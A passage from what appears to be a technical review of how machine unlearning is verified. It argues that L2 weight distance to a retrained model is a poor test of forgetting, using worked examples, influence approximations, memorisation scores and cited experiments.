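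Even a perfectly matched comparison would fail some models that have forgotten the data. If a developer answers a deletion request by retraining from scratch with a new seed, the result is exact unlearning, but its weights may be as far from the same-seed reference as the retrained models of Wei and colleagues were from one another. Fixing the seed makes it possible for a method that edits the original model to reach a small distance, but a large distance still doesn't prove that data remains.

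The developer also needs the original seed, code and data order, and still has to retrain. In a federated system, each remaining client would have to record its random choices and repeat them.

### Paired seeds in RULER

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) shows that matching seeds can help, but that the benefit is easily lost. In its main experiments, on ten tabular datasets, each original model shares its seed with a retrained model. The experiments compare embeddings instead of weights. A record's embedding is the list of values that the network computes for it just before the output layer. Reordered units cause the same problem for embeddings as for weights, because each position in the list belongs to a particular hidden unit.

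For each record $x$, they calculate $\mathrm{sim}(x)$, the cosine similarity between its embeddings in the unlearned and the retrained model. Their main measure subtracts the typical value for retained records from the average for forgotten ones:

$$M_2=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathrm{sim}(x)\;-\;\operatorname*{median}_{x\in D\setminus S}\,\mathrm{sim}(x)$$

Subtracting the retain set's result helps control for variation between training runs. This variation affects retained and forgotten records alike, so much of it should cancel. An L2 distance between weights lacks this control because it combines the effects of all the records, and the retain set's part can't be separated out and subtracted.

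A value of 0 means that the two models agree equally well on forgotten and retained records, and Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as a sign of residual memory. With 5% of the records in the forget set, four unlearning methods had average values between −0.001 and −0.002. The researchers could detect these small effects partly because they trained each model on the whole dataset at every step, which eliminated variation from batch order.

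When Cosma and Finke repeated the experiment with batches of 128 records, $M_2$ changed sign for three of the four methods, to between +0.005 and +0.006, and was no longer distinguishable from 0 for the fourth. Batch order had shifted $M_2$ by several times the size of the effect they were looking for. The original and retrained models shared a seed but were trained on different numbers of records, and shuffling lists of different lengths generally gives different orders even with the same seed. Cosma and Finke conclude that ordinary batch training invalidates the paired-seed baseline for $M_2$. This is a serious restriction, because developers normally train deep networks in batches.

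Because the measure also needs a retrained model, they recommend it for audits, and not for checking individual deletion requests or very large models.

### Aligning hidden units

Researchers could instead reorder one model's hidden units to match the other's before measuring the distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\theta^u,\theta^r)=\min_{\pi}\|\theta^u-\pi(\theta^r)\|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all the reorderings that leave the retrained model's function unchanged. For the two four-weight networks with swapped units in the previous section, alignment reduces the distance from 5.10 to 0. Alignment doesn't help with the rescaled network because its units are already in the right order. Researchers would therefore also have to put each unit on a standard scale.

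If the other layers stay fixed, fast algorithms can find the exact best order for a 64-unit layer without trying all $10^{89}$ orders. This is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. With several layers, the best order for one depends on the order of the next, so practical algorithms go through the layers repeatedly and may miss the best overall match.

Alignment removes only the differences that come from the order of the units. One network may use two units for a job that another divides among five, and then no reordering makes them match. The search also picks whichever order gives the smallest distance, so it brings even unrelated networks somewhat closer together. An aligned distance of 90, for example, would mean little until researchers had also aligned pairs of retrained models and measured the distance between them.

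Alignment would help only if it brought retrained models closer to one another than to the original model. It might instead shrink all the distances by a similar amount. Mahdavi and colleagues cite research on merging models by reordering their units, but they don't align the models before measuring their parameter gap. Wei and colleagues don't report trying alignment either, but their four models would be a good test case because the difference in forget-set accuracy is large and the unaligned distances don't reflect it at all.

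### Comparing with the spread of many retrained models

A developer can also accept retraining variation and measure it by retraining $K$ models with different seeds and calculating the distances between them. The developer then checks whether the unlearned model is unusually far from the group. This method doesn't require matched seeds or aligned units, and it bases the threshold on measured variation instead of setting it arbitrarily. By this standard, the distance of 141.757 in the experiment by Wei and colleagues isn't large.

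Three retrained models are too few for a formal test. Suppose the unlearned model is another independent draw from the distribution of $K$ retrained models. If all $K+1$ models are ranked by their average distance to the others, the unlearned model has a $1/(K+1)$ probability of being the most distant by chance. With three retrained models this is 25%, and reducing it to the conventional 5% takes 19. Mahdavi and colleagues report that unlearning a ResNet-18 took about 180 seconds and retraining it took 6,300. At that rate, training 19 reference models would take about 33 hours.

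Cosma and Finke used a version of this approach to check $M_2$. They retrained ten models on each of their ten datasets and computed $M_2$ for all 45 pairs per dataset. The 450 values centred roughly on 0, so $M_2$ has no obvious bias when both models have been properly retrained. But the two models in each pair had different seeds, whereas each unlearned model had the same seed as its reference. The spread of the 450 values is therefore not a reliable guide to how much $M_2$ should vary between models with the same seed.

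Knowing the spread doesn't make the distance more sensitive to the forget set, so researchers should run the same test on the original model. If the original model falls within the spread, as it did for Wei and colleagues, finding an unlearned model there too is not evidence that it forgot the data.

An unlearned model outside the spread may have forgotten the data too. When weights are perpendicular, the distance depends only on the lengths of the two lists. Suppose an unlearning method happens to increase the length of a model's weights from 100 to 110, perhaps through extra training on the retain set. Its distance from a retrained model of length 100.3 would then be

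$$\sqrt{110^2+100.3^2}\approx148.9$$

This distance is well above the 141.9 between retrained models, and with enough retrained models the difference would be statistically significant. But the difference would reflect the size of the weights, and the model might retain no information about the deleted data.

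## Overlap between the data to be forgotten and the data that stays

Even if training were deterministic, so that the distance between the original and the retrained model came entirely from the forget set, that distance would be a poor measure of what the model remembers. Much of what a model learns from a forget set could also have been learned from the retain set, and a distance doesn't separate this overlap from what the model could have learned only from the forget set.

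### Why a retrained model recognises images it never saw

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, picked 5,000 of them at random as the forget set and retrained on the other 35,000. The retrained model correctly classified 86.32% of the forget set and 85.91% of the test images. Neither set was used in retraining, but the model could still recognise a ship in a forgotten photograph because the remaining data included thousands of other photographs of ships.

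How an unlearned model should perform on the forgotten data depends on which records are removed. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) compared two kinds of forget set from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A model retrained without 200 random images had an average loss of 0.33 on them, which corresponds to a typical probability of 72% for the correct digit. When every image of one digit was removed instead, the retrained model's loss on those images was about 4.4, or a typical probability of about 1%. A method that made a model fail on all 200 random images would therefore remove knowledge that the retrained model has.

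### Shared, unique and joint information

Wei and colleagues describe this with a tool from information theory called partial information decomposition. They start from mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing the data reduces uncertainty about the weights, and divide what the two sets provide into:

- shared information, which either set could have supplied alone
- unique information, which only one of the sets could have supplied
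- joint information, which requires both sets together.

For example, a company's language model might be trained on both a forget set and a retain set. Documents in both sets state that Lyon is in France, so that fact is shared. Only the forget set states that Anna is employee 4417, so that fact is unique to it. Only the retain set states that employee 4417 works in Lyon. That Anna works in Lyon is joint information, because it follows only from the two sets together.

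Retraining removes whatever the forget set adds once the retain set is known:

$$I(\theta;\,S\mid D\setminus S)=\mathrm{Unique}(S)+\mathrm{Joint}(S,\,D\setminus S)$$

The shared part doesn't appear in this expression, so it survives retraining. Wei and colleagues then argue that the joint part is small enough to ignore, so an unlearning method should remove only the unique part. Removing shared patterns as well would make the model worse at its task, especially for the remaining clients whose data resembles the departing client's. The removal also might not last, since further training on the retain set would restore those patterns.

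*LoTUS* (2025) similarly separates "subset-specific" information to remove from "global" information to keep, but only for forget sets that contain some of a class's images, not all of them. Wei and colleagues don't calculate any of the quantities in their decomposition for a real network, so the decomposition defines the goal but doesn't provide a measurement.

### A model that stores one mean

A model with a single weight shows what a distance measures instead. Suppose the weight is the mean of the training values, with 900 values in the retain set and 100 in the forget set. If $m_r$ and $m_f$ are the means of the two sets, then

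$$\theta^o=0.9\,m_r+0.1\,m_f,\qquad \theta^r=m_r,\qquad \theta^o-\theta^r=0.1\,(m_f-m_r)$$

If the retained and forgotten values have the same mean, the shift is 0. If their means differ by 2, it is 0.2. The individual values affect the shift only through these means. Suppose half the retained values are 0 and half are 4, and all the forgotten values are 4. Every forgotten value also occurs hundreds of times in the retain set, but the shift is still 0.2 because the forget set raises the overall mean.

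Suppose the model also has a second weight, which stores the mean of a separate category and is 0 if the category is empty. The forget set is the only record in that category, with a value of 0.2. Removing it changes the second weight by 0.2 and leaves the first unchanged. The L2 distance is again 0.2, but this time the model had stored one person's value exactly. The distance measures only the forget set's net effect on the weights, so it can't distinguish a små shift in an average of many records from the removal of a record unlike any other in the data.

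The mean also helps to distinguish two distances that are easy to confuse. The distance between the original and the retrained model is how far deletion should move the weights. Verification error, the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model, is supposed to show whether a method worked. Overlap can make the original-to-retrained distance small. A method that returns the original model unchanged has that distance as its verification error, so it passes the test when overlap is heavy.

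If the model is a single mean and $m_f=m_r$, the original and retrained models are identical, so the original should pass. In a network, however, the overlap is rarely complete. It may have learned most of a forget set as general patterns but memorized a few records, and those records may barely affect the total distance.

Wei and colleagues conflate two comparisons. They object to measuring the distance between unlearned and retrained models, but their argument about overlap is that similar data can make the unlearned model hard to tell from the original. That is a problem for verification error only because an unchanged model would then pass. The distances they measured don't demonstrate this problem, since retraining variation accounts for them. In another experiment they varied the overlap between clients, but they reported accuracy rather than distances.

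### The influence approximation

For a network, influence functions give an approximate counterpart to the mean's shift. They estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a record. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss on forgotten record $j$ at the original weights, which points in the direction that raises that loss fastest. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss on the retain set, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

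At the end of training, the gradients on the forget set and the retain set cancel, so the retain set's gradient is $-\sum_j g_j$. After retraining, the retain set's gradient is zero by itself. If the curvature stays roughly constant between the two models, the change in weights must satisfy $H(\theta^r-\theta^o)\approx\sum_j g_j$, and therefore

$$\theta^r-\theta^o\approx\sum_{j\in S}H^{-1}g_j$$

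Each forgotten record contributes one term, and the terms can cancel. The distance is the length of their sum, so it doesn't reveal how large the individual terms were. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) likewise treats additive estimates of a group's influence as able to hide structure within the group. For the single mean, the formula is exact and gives $0.1\,(m_r-m_f)$, as before.

The retain set enters through $H$. In directions where many retained records constrain the weights, the curvature is high and $H^{-1}$ makes a forgotten record's contribution small. Zhao and colleagues prove an exact version of this for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For one forgotten record,

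$$\text{error after retraining}=\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)\times\text{error before deletion}$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $k$ is the record's "self-leverage", a measure of how distinctive it is given the retained data. Suppose each weight predicts the value for one category, and the penalty is equivalent to adding a tenth of a record with value 0. If 99 other records share the forgotten record's category, deletion raises the error on it by 1%. If it was alone in its category, the error becomes 11 times as large. Self-leverage therefore captures what a distance misses, which is whether other data supports the prediction.

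The approximation is less reliable for deep networks because it holds only near the starting weights. Zhao and colleagues used a related formula to predict how the outputs of models unlearned with gradient-based methods would differ from those of a retrained model. On forget sets from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlations between predicted and actual differences were 0.89 to 0.98. But the unlearned models were within 0.005 of the retrained model in L2 distance, and the retrained model had started from the original model's weights. On a language model with about a billion parameters, a version of the formula that needs less compute ranked which retained examples unlearning would disturb most, with correlations of only 0.26 to 0.49.

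### Is the joint part negligible?

Wei and colleagues base their case for ignoring joint information on the same approximation. They write $R$ for everything it leaves out:

$$\theta^r-\theta^o=H^{-1}\sum_{j\in S}g_j+R$$

They place the joint information mainly in $R$ and then drop $R$ under a standard smoothness assumption.

However, the forget set and the retain set already interact in the main term, because $H$ comes from the retain set. For example, suppose a ridge regression has one weight, predicts that weight for every record, and has a penalty that counts as one extra record with value 0. Fitting it to the values $+1$ and $-1$ gives a weight of 0, and so does fitting it to $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. If we delete one $+1$ from each dataset, the deleted record's gradient is $-1$ in both cases, but the curvature of the retained loss is 2 in the smaller dataset and 4 in the larger one,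 so the retrained weights are $-1/2$ and $-1/4$. The approximation is exact here and $R$ is zero, but the effect of deleting the same record from the same model depends on the retained data.

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) turn such cases into a general result about unlearning methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. One learner they consider stores the smallest positive example as its threshold. It stores 3 whether the positive examples are at 3 and 4 or at 3 and 90. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 in the first case and 90 in the second, and no method can tell from the model and the deleted record which is right. For a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, they prove that deleting a single record can leave the two correct answers any distance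 apart.

These are worst cases for simple learners. Radić and colleagues leave modern architectures as an open question and do not measure joint information as the decomposition defines it. But their results rule out the general claim that the effect of deletion depends only on the forget set.

The smoothness assumption is also weaker than Wei and colleagues need. It limits how quickly the curvature can change, which makes $R$ small if deletion barely moves the weights, but removing a whole client may move them a lot. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that influence estimates for large groups of records correlated well with the true effects on real datasets, though the errors could still be large. It also showed that the correlation need not hold in general.

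Records within the forget set interact too. If a dataset contains two copies of an unusual photograph, removing one changes the model little because it can still learn from the other, but removing both may change it a lot. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a term for such dependencies. The term grows with the fraction of the data removed and helps most when the removed records are correlated. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) finds that simply adding up individual influences leaves out large pairwise interactions among near-duplicates.

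Wei and colleagues' results fit poorly with a local approximation, because a formula based on the curvature at one point can't describe the path between their original and retrained models, which they placed in different basins. Their unlearning method comes close to the retrained model's accuracy while targeting only unique information. This could mean that there was little joint information, or that the method happened to remove it too. They can't tell which, because they have no way to measure joint information. The assumption may well be harmless when one of ten similar clients leaves, but their derivation doesn't establish that.

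### Scoring how much the model memorised each record

To separate unique from shared information in practice, Wei and colleagues give each forgotten record a memorisation score. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x,y)=\Pr\left[f_{\theta^o}(x)=y\right]-\Pr\left[f_{\theta^r}(x)=y\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the label that a model with weights $\theta$ predicts. They estimate the second probability by averaging over three retrained models. An image that every model classifies correctly scores 0, since the retain set was enough to learn it. An image that only the original model gets right scores 1. The average score over a forget set is the difference between the original and retrained models' accuracy on it.

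Wei and colleagues adapted their score from one by Vitaly Feldman, which *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) also uses. Feldman's score leaves out a single record at a time, while theirs leaves out the whole forget set, which suits unlearning better. If both copies of the unusual photograph are in the forget set, each has a low score under Feldman's definition because the other copy remains in training. Both can score highly when the whole forget set is removed.

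The grouped memorisation evaluation sorts the forget set by memorisation score, divides it into groups and compares the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's in each group. It treats the top 20% as memorised and the rest as mostly shared, but this cutoff is a convention, not a measured boundary.

The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, after one of ten clients left. FedOSD is an earlier method that raises the model's error on the departing client's data while trying to limit the damage to the other clients. FedMemPrune, which Wei and colleagues propose, finds weights that the remaining clients' data hardly affects, resets them to random values and trains the model further on the retain set. In the even split, every client has a similar mix of classes.

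| Split and model | Whole forget set | Most memorised 5% | Least memorised 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, FedOSD | 81.21% | 54.00% | 85.72% |
| Even, FedMemPrune | 80.80% | 30.80% | 89.47% |
| Even, retrained | 81.37% | 23.20% | 91.14% |
| Uneven, FedOSD | 61.53% | 56.09% | 62.30% |
| Uneven, FedMemPrune | 60.37% | 27.25% | 63.44% |
| Uneven, retrained | 61.30% | 21.74% | 65.28% |

In the even split, FedOSD's accuracy is within 0.16 points of the retrained model's on the whole forget set but 30.80 points too high on the most memorised images. FedOSD's model is about 19 points too accurate on the top 20% of images and 5 points too inaccurate on the other 80%, so the two errors cancel in the average. The model has kept much of what it memorised and lost some of what it should have kept. Average accuracy hides this much as a distance hides the individual terms of a sum.

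However, the gap of 30.80 points is probably inflated, because Wei and colleagues appear to use the same three retrained models to rank the images and to set the baseline. Suppose each retrained model independently has an even chance of classifying a certain kind of image correctly. On about one in eight of those images, all three models will be wrong, and those images will land in the top group with a baseline of 0%. A fourth retrained model would get about half of them right, so it would seem not to have forgotten images it had never seen. A fair baseline would need retrained models that weren't used in the ranking. This problem doesn't explain why FedMemPrune is 23 points closer to retraining than the other method, because both are tested on the same images.

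With the even split, the retrained models score 81.37% on the forget set but only 62.29% on test images, although neither set should be easier than the other when the split is random. This could be because each client drew its tenth of the images independently, so that clients had some images in common. An image from the departing client would then have a 61% chance ($1-0.9^9$) of also being in the retain set. If the retrained models classify these shared images perfectly and the rest as accurately as test images, they should score 90.2% on the CIFAR-10 forget set, which is close to the 90.31% that Wei and colleagues report.

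This is only a conjecture, because the paper describes the forgotten images as absent from the remaining data. If it is right, much of the overlap in the even split consists of identical images rather than shared patterns. The uneven split doesn't show this anomaly, with 61.30% on the forget set and 63.89% on test images. FedOSD's gap on the most memorised images is even larger in that split, at 34.35 points.

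### Forget sets that resemble the retained data

Overlap also affects how hard data is to forget. Wei and colleagues trained the original CIFAR-10 model further on the retain set, varying how similar the clients' data was. When the clients had nearly the same mix of classes, the model still classified 99.60% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77.76% for a retrained model. On the most memorised 5%, it scored 100%, compared with 7% for retraining. When each client held a single class of its own, further training reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0%, the same as retraining. But the models in that case were only 14% to 16% accurate on test images, so they had learned little to begin with.

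When a method does remove information, it may also reduce the model's accuracy on similar retained records. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) made CIFAR-100 models forget the class "aquarium fish" and measured accuracy on the four other classes in the "fish" category separately from the remaining 95. Several existing methods reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to very low levels but also reduced it on retained images, particularly those of the other fish. A class with its own label can therefore still share most of its visual features with retained classes.

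Such experiments can't show whether the data or the structure of the model is responsible. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed and varied only how much the model's internal representations of the two kinds of data overlap. More overlap between the representations led to more collateral damage.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues looked for this damage in individual images. For each forgotten image, they found the retained image of the same class with the most similar embedding, and they used the resulting 4,575 distinct neighbours as a separate test set. They compared a method that resets the weights most important to the forget set with a variant that first subtracts each weight's importance to the retain set. On this test set, the original method was 0.31 points less accurate than retraining, and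 the variant was 0.04 points less accurate.

The difference amounts to about 12 images, and the paper doesn't report variation between seeds. The original method also harmed the neighbours less than the retain set as a whole, where it lost 0.49 points. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the neighbours have many similar images around them, so the model easily relearns them when it trains on the retain set afterwards. If so, unusual retained images are most at risk, and a test set of nearest neighbours tends to leave them out.

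Their reference model also trained for 35 passes through the data and the original for 50, so part of the difference between the two may come from shorter training rather than from the missing images. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns more generally that a retrained reference depends on one training recipe.

### Objections to removing only what is unique

Like verification error, memorisation scores require retraining, but they need several retrained models, and a developer could use one of those instead of the unlearned model. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* considers proxies that need less computation, including one based on how sharply the loss curves around a record. But a proxy calculated from the original model alone can't reflect which other records are to be forgotten. It would give the two copies of the unusual photograph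 the same scores whether one or both were in the forget set.

People may also want to remove more than retraining would. Suppose a person has ten photographs deleted, but five more in a friend's album stay in the retain set. The retrained model may still recognise that person, and by Wei and colleagues' definition an unlearned model should too. The person can reasonably object, and the remedy is to add the five photographs to the forget set. No such remedy exists if the model infers a customer's likely income from patterns in other people's purchases. Preventing this inference requires deliberately making the model differ from a retrained one, which is a separate goal from removing the influence of the customer's records.

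A copyrighted document can contain both information found in other documents and information unique to it. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for language models, requires an unlearned model to keep facts that retained documents also contain but to stop reproducing the forgotten document's exact wording. A single memorisation score for the whole document can't show whether a model meets both requirements.

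## Why a small distance does not show that data is forgotten

When the original and retrained models share most of their training data, their weights can be close, so an unlearned model can also be close to the retrained one without having forgotten anything. If the distance is small enough, the unlearned and retrained models will give nearly identical outputs, including on the records to be forgotten, but how small it must be depends on the model, and researchers rarely know the threshold.

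### How closeness limits the difference in outputs

Thudi and colleagues make the argument precise. Take one input $x$, such as a photograph, and treat the model's output for it as a function of the weights. This function is continuous, so as verification error goes to 0, the unlearned model's output converges to the retrained model's. For weights that are close enough together, there is also a limit on how far apart the outputs can be:

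$$\|f_{\theta^u}(x)-f_{\theta^r}(x)\|\le K_x\,\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's full list of outputs for $x$, and $K_x$ measures how sensitive those outputs are to changes in the weights. For a finite set of inputs, the largest $K_x$, written $K$, bounds the sensitivity for every input in the set. Halving the verification error therefore halves the limit on how much the outputs can differ for any input in the set.

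A forget set is finite, so the result covers every forgotten record. If $K$ times the distance were tiny, the unlearned and retrained models would give almost identical outputs for each forgotten photograph, and a membership inference test based on those outputs could hardly tell the two models apart.

But $K$ may be large. In a linear model, $K_x$ is the Euclidean length of the record's feature vector. In a deep network, each layer multiplies the effect of changes in earlier layers, so sensitivity can grow quickly with depth. For example, a chain of ten layers with one unit each, no relu and a weight of 2 in every layer turns an input of 1 into an output of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Adding 0.01 to the first weight changes the output by $0.01\times2^9=5.12$, which is 512 times the change in the weights.

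Two classifiers' lists of predicted probabilities can never be more than $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ apart, which happens when each model is certain of a different label. The inequality therefore narrows the possible difference in predictions only if $K$ times the distance between the weights is below 1.41. All six methods that *SUPREME* tested on ResNet-18 ended about 32 from the retrained model, so $K$ would have to be below about 0.044. The same $K$ would also have to hold along the whole line between the two models, because a constant that is valid near one set of weights may be far too small elsewhere.

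Thudi and colleagues reached much smaller distances with DistilBERT, a language model that they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Verification error ranged from 4.35 down to 0.43, depending on how they trained it. $K$ would have to be below 0.33 for the larger error and below 3.3 for the smaller one, but they don't report its value. They acknowledge that they can measure how far the error falls from a baseline but don't know how small it needs to be.

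Their reference model also limits what these distances can show. By their description, both models in each comparison started from weights already trained on the whole dataset three times, including the batch to be removed. The "retrained" model skipped that batch only during one further pass, so even a verification error of 0 would not have shown that the unlearned model had forgotten those reviews. The setup was adequate for their purpose of checking whether their lower-compute estimate tracks verification error, but it doesn't establish what distance is small enough.

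### Two networks with nearly identical weights

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, proved how little a small distance guarantees when nothing limits the model's sensitivity. Their Theorem 1 concerns linear networks, which multiply the input by one layer of weights after another without applying relu. It uses three measures of behaviour:

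- test error, $R$
- adversarial error, $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, which is the share of inputs that an attacker can make the model misclassify by changing the input by a distance of at most $\delta$
- unfairness, $\Gamma$, which is the difference in accuracy between a majority and a minority group.

According to the theorem, there is a distribution of data such that for any $\epsilon,\alpha\ge0$ there are two fully connected linear networks with $\ell$ layers, with weights $\mathcal{W}_1$ and $\mathcal{W}_2$, for which all of the following hold:

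$$\begin{aligned}
\|\mathcal{W}_1-\mathcal{W}_2\|_F&\le\epsilon\\
R(f_{\mathcal{W}_1})&\le R(f_{\mathcal{W}_2})+\alpha\\
R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_{\mathcal{W}_1})&\ge R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_{\mathcal{W}_2})+1-2\alpha\\
\Gamma(f_{\mathcal{W}_1})&=\Gamma(f_{\mathcal{W}_2})-1
\end{aligned}$$

Two networks can be arbitrarily close in test error and in L2 distance over all their weights, while one resists small attacks that nearly always defeat the other. One may also treat a majority and a minority group equally, while the other is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority.

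The statement needs some small corrections, which don't change the conclusion. The third line has the networks the wrong way round, because in the proof $\mathcal{W}_2$ has the larger adversarial error. The distance $\epsilon$ must be above 0, since identical networks can't behave differently. The minority's share of the data, $\alpha$, must also be above 0, and the distribution depends on it.

In the construction, each layer multiplies each feature by a single weight without mixing features, and the sign of the sum at the end decides the label. The first $m-1$ of the $m$ features have a weight of 1 in the first layer and $\sigma$ in each later layer. The last feature has a weight of $\sigma_1$ in each later layer. In the first layer its weight is 0 in network 1 and $\epsilon$ in network 2, which is the only difference between the networks. The later layers amplify this difference, so across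 all $\ell$ layers the last feature's overall weight is 0 in network 1 and $\sigma_1^{\ell-1}\epsilon$ in network 2.

In the majority group, every ordinary feature is 1 for a positive record and −1 for a negative one, and the last feature is 0. Minority records have the same ordinary features, but their last feature is 1 with the opposite sign to the label. Network 1 ignores the last feature and labels everyone correctly. Network 2 also labels the majority correctly, but for the minority the last feature outweighs all the others if $\sigma_1^{\ell-1}\epsilon>(m-1)\sigma^{\ell-1}$. An attacker who changes the last feature by $\delta$ can reverse network 2's answer for the majority as well if

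$$\sigma_1^{\ell-1}\,\epsilon\,\delta>(m-1)\,\sigma^{\ell-1}$$

Suppose there are 100 ordinary features, $\epsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$. With three layers, $\sigma_1$ has to be above 316, which looks contrived, but with eleven layers 3.2 is enough. The last feature's first-layer weight of 0.01 is then multiplied by $3.2^{10}$, or about 112,590, which gives an overall weight of about 1,126, while the ordinary features together contribute 100. Changing the last feature by 0.1 moves the sum by about 113 and reverses the answer.

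This doesn't contradict the convergence argument. If the later weights stay at 3.2 while the first-layer weight shrinks, the attack stops working below about 0.009 and the minority gets correct labels below about 0.0009. Network 2's outputs converge to network 1's, as Thudi and colleagues would predict. Goel and colleagues instead choose the network after $\epsilon$, and the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma$ that they need grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. How small the distance must be therefore depends on the network, and no single threshold works for all networks. A reader who knows the distance but not the network's sensitivity can't tell whether the distance is small enough.

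The theorem describes a worst case. Goel and colleagues chose both networks' weights by hand instead of getting them from training or unlearning. A penalty on squared weights would make a network less likely to amplify a feature that is 0 in nearly all the data. Still, the last feature could be a mark found only in the deleted records. Network 1 would then have forgotten the mark, and network 2 would be an unlearned model in which a weight of 0.01 remains.

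### A weight that only one record uses

A small distance can mislead even in a linear model, which has no stacked layers to amplify a small change in the weights. Suppose a hospital predicts the cost of a stay from 1,001 features. The first 1,000 are 500 pairs of duplicates, such as a measurement that the hospital stores in two places. The last feature marks a rare diagnosis that only one patient has, and this patient asks the hospital to delete their data.

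In the retrained model, each of the 1,000 shared weights is 0.1. The last weight is 0 because no remaining record uses it and a small penalty on weights keeps it there. For simplicity, assume the original model differs only in its last weight, which is 0.5. Model A comes from a method that sets the last weight to 0 but also adds 0.02 to one weight in each pair and subtracts 0.02 from the other. The changes within each pair cancel out because its two features always have the same value. Model B is the unchanged original.

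| Model | Weights in each pair | Last weight | Predictions compared with the retrained model's | L2 distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 and 0.08 | 0 | identical for every patient | 0.632 | 0.981 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 too high for anyone with the diagnosis | 0.5 | 0.988 |

The figures follow from the definitions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad&\sqrt{1000\times0.02^2}=0.632,&\quad\cos\varphi&=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10.4}}=0.981\\
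\text{B:}\quad&\sqrt{0.5^2}=0.5,&\quad\cos\varphi&=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10.25}}=0.988
\end{aligned}$$

Both measures place model B closer to the retrained model than model A is, even though B has forgotten nothing and A predicts exactly what a model that never saw the patient would predict. The gap is even larger when histograms are compared. With bins centred on 0, 0.01 and so on up to 0.5, and one added to each count to avoid infinities, the KL divergence from the retrained model is about 5.9 nats for A and 0.0007 for B.

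In L2 distance, many small, harmless weight differences can add up to more than one large difference that reveals the data. Suppose model A has forgotten the data but differs slightly from a model retrained without it in every shared weight. Model B matches the retrained model except in one weight, which is off by 0.5 and reveals the data. With 1,000 shared weights, A is farther from the retrained model than B once each shared weight in A differs by more than about 0.016. With a million, a difference of just over 0.0005 per weight is enough.

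Izzo and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data. They represented 2,100 Yelp reviews by 200 users as counts of 1,500 common words, and trained a linear model to predict whether each review was positive. They also ran the artificial-feature test described earlier. A version of the influence approximation from the previous section came closer to the retrained weights in L2 distance than their own method. But when they deleted larger groups of reviews, the approximation failed to remove the artificial feature's weight, while their method removed much more of it. They concluded that L2 distance alone isn't sufficient, especially where privacy is the main concern.

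The two tests sometimes agree. In their logistic regression experiments on sparse synthetic data, with 100 deleted records, the influence method left 84% of both the original distance and the artificial feature's weight, while their method left 13% of the distance and none of the weight. The matching figures for the influence method suggest that the artificial feature accounted for most of the original distance. L2 distance can therefore detect a trace of the deleted data when that trace makes up most of the distance.

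### Distance and membership risk in trained networks

In the 27 sets of models described earlier, Thudi and colleagues found no tendency for models closer to retraining to carry less membership risk, which is evidence against treating small distances as a sign of forgetting in trained networks. The correlation between distance and risk was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. To calculate the risk, they trained a separate model on half the training data and measured how uncertain its predictions were for records it had and hadn't seen. They used these measurements to convert each unlearned model's uncertainty about the deleted record into an estimated probability that the record was in its training data.

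The sample is small. Even if each correlation uses all 27 sets, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.60 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and from −0.40 to 0.36 on CIFAR-100. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

In another, more telling experiment, Thudi and colleagues deliberately reduced verification error by adding a training penalty that discourages widely spread output scores, which makes the weights move less. Stronger penalties produced lower verification error in both ResNet-18 and VGG-19, another image classifier. But the strength of the penalty had no consistent relationship with the deleted record's risk score after unlearning. The correlations were often weak and differed in sign between settings. Even without the penalty, unlearning roughly halved the risk score.

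A likely reason is that the penalty keeps all the models closer to their starting weights, whatever data they learn from. The distance between an unlearned and a retrained model then shrinks even if the unlearning method is no better at removing data. In one comparison on ResNet-18, the strongest penalty reduced the estimated error from 132 to 11.5, but test accuracy fell from 77% to 35%. An unlearned model and a retrained one will be close if neither has learned much from its data.

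### Random forget sets and the unchanged model

A method that does nothing can also end up a small distance from the retrained model. Researchers often choose forget sets at random, and *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning* (Wichert and Sikdar, 2024) found that the unlearned model then usually remains similar to the original. A small distance therefore doesn't show whether the method removed anything or kept the original weights. Goel and colleagues list three earlier studies that used L2 distance, including *DeltaGrad*, and classify all three as removing random records, although Izzo and colleagues also tested outliers and the artificial feature.

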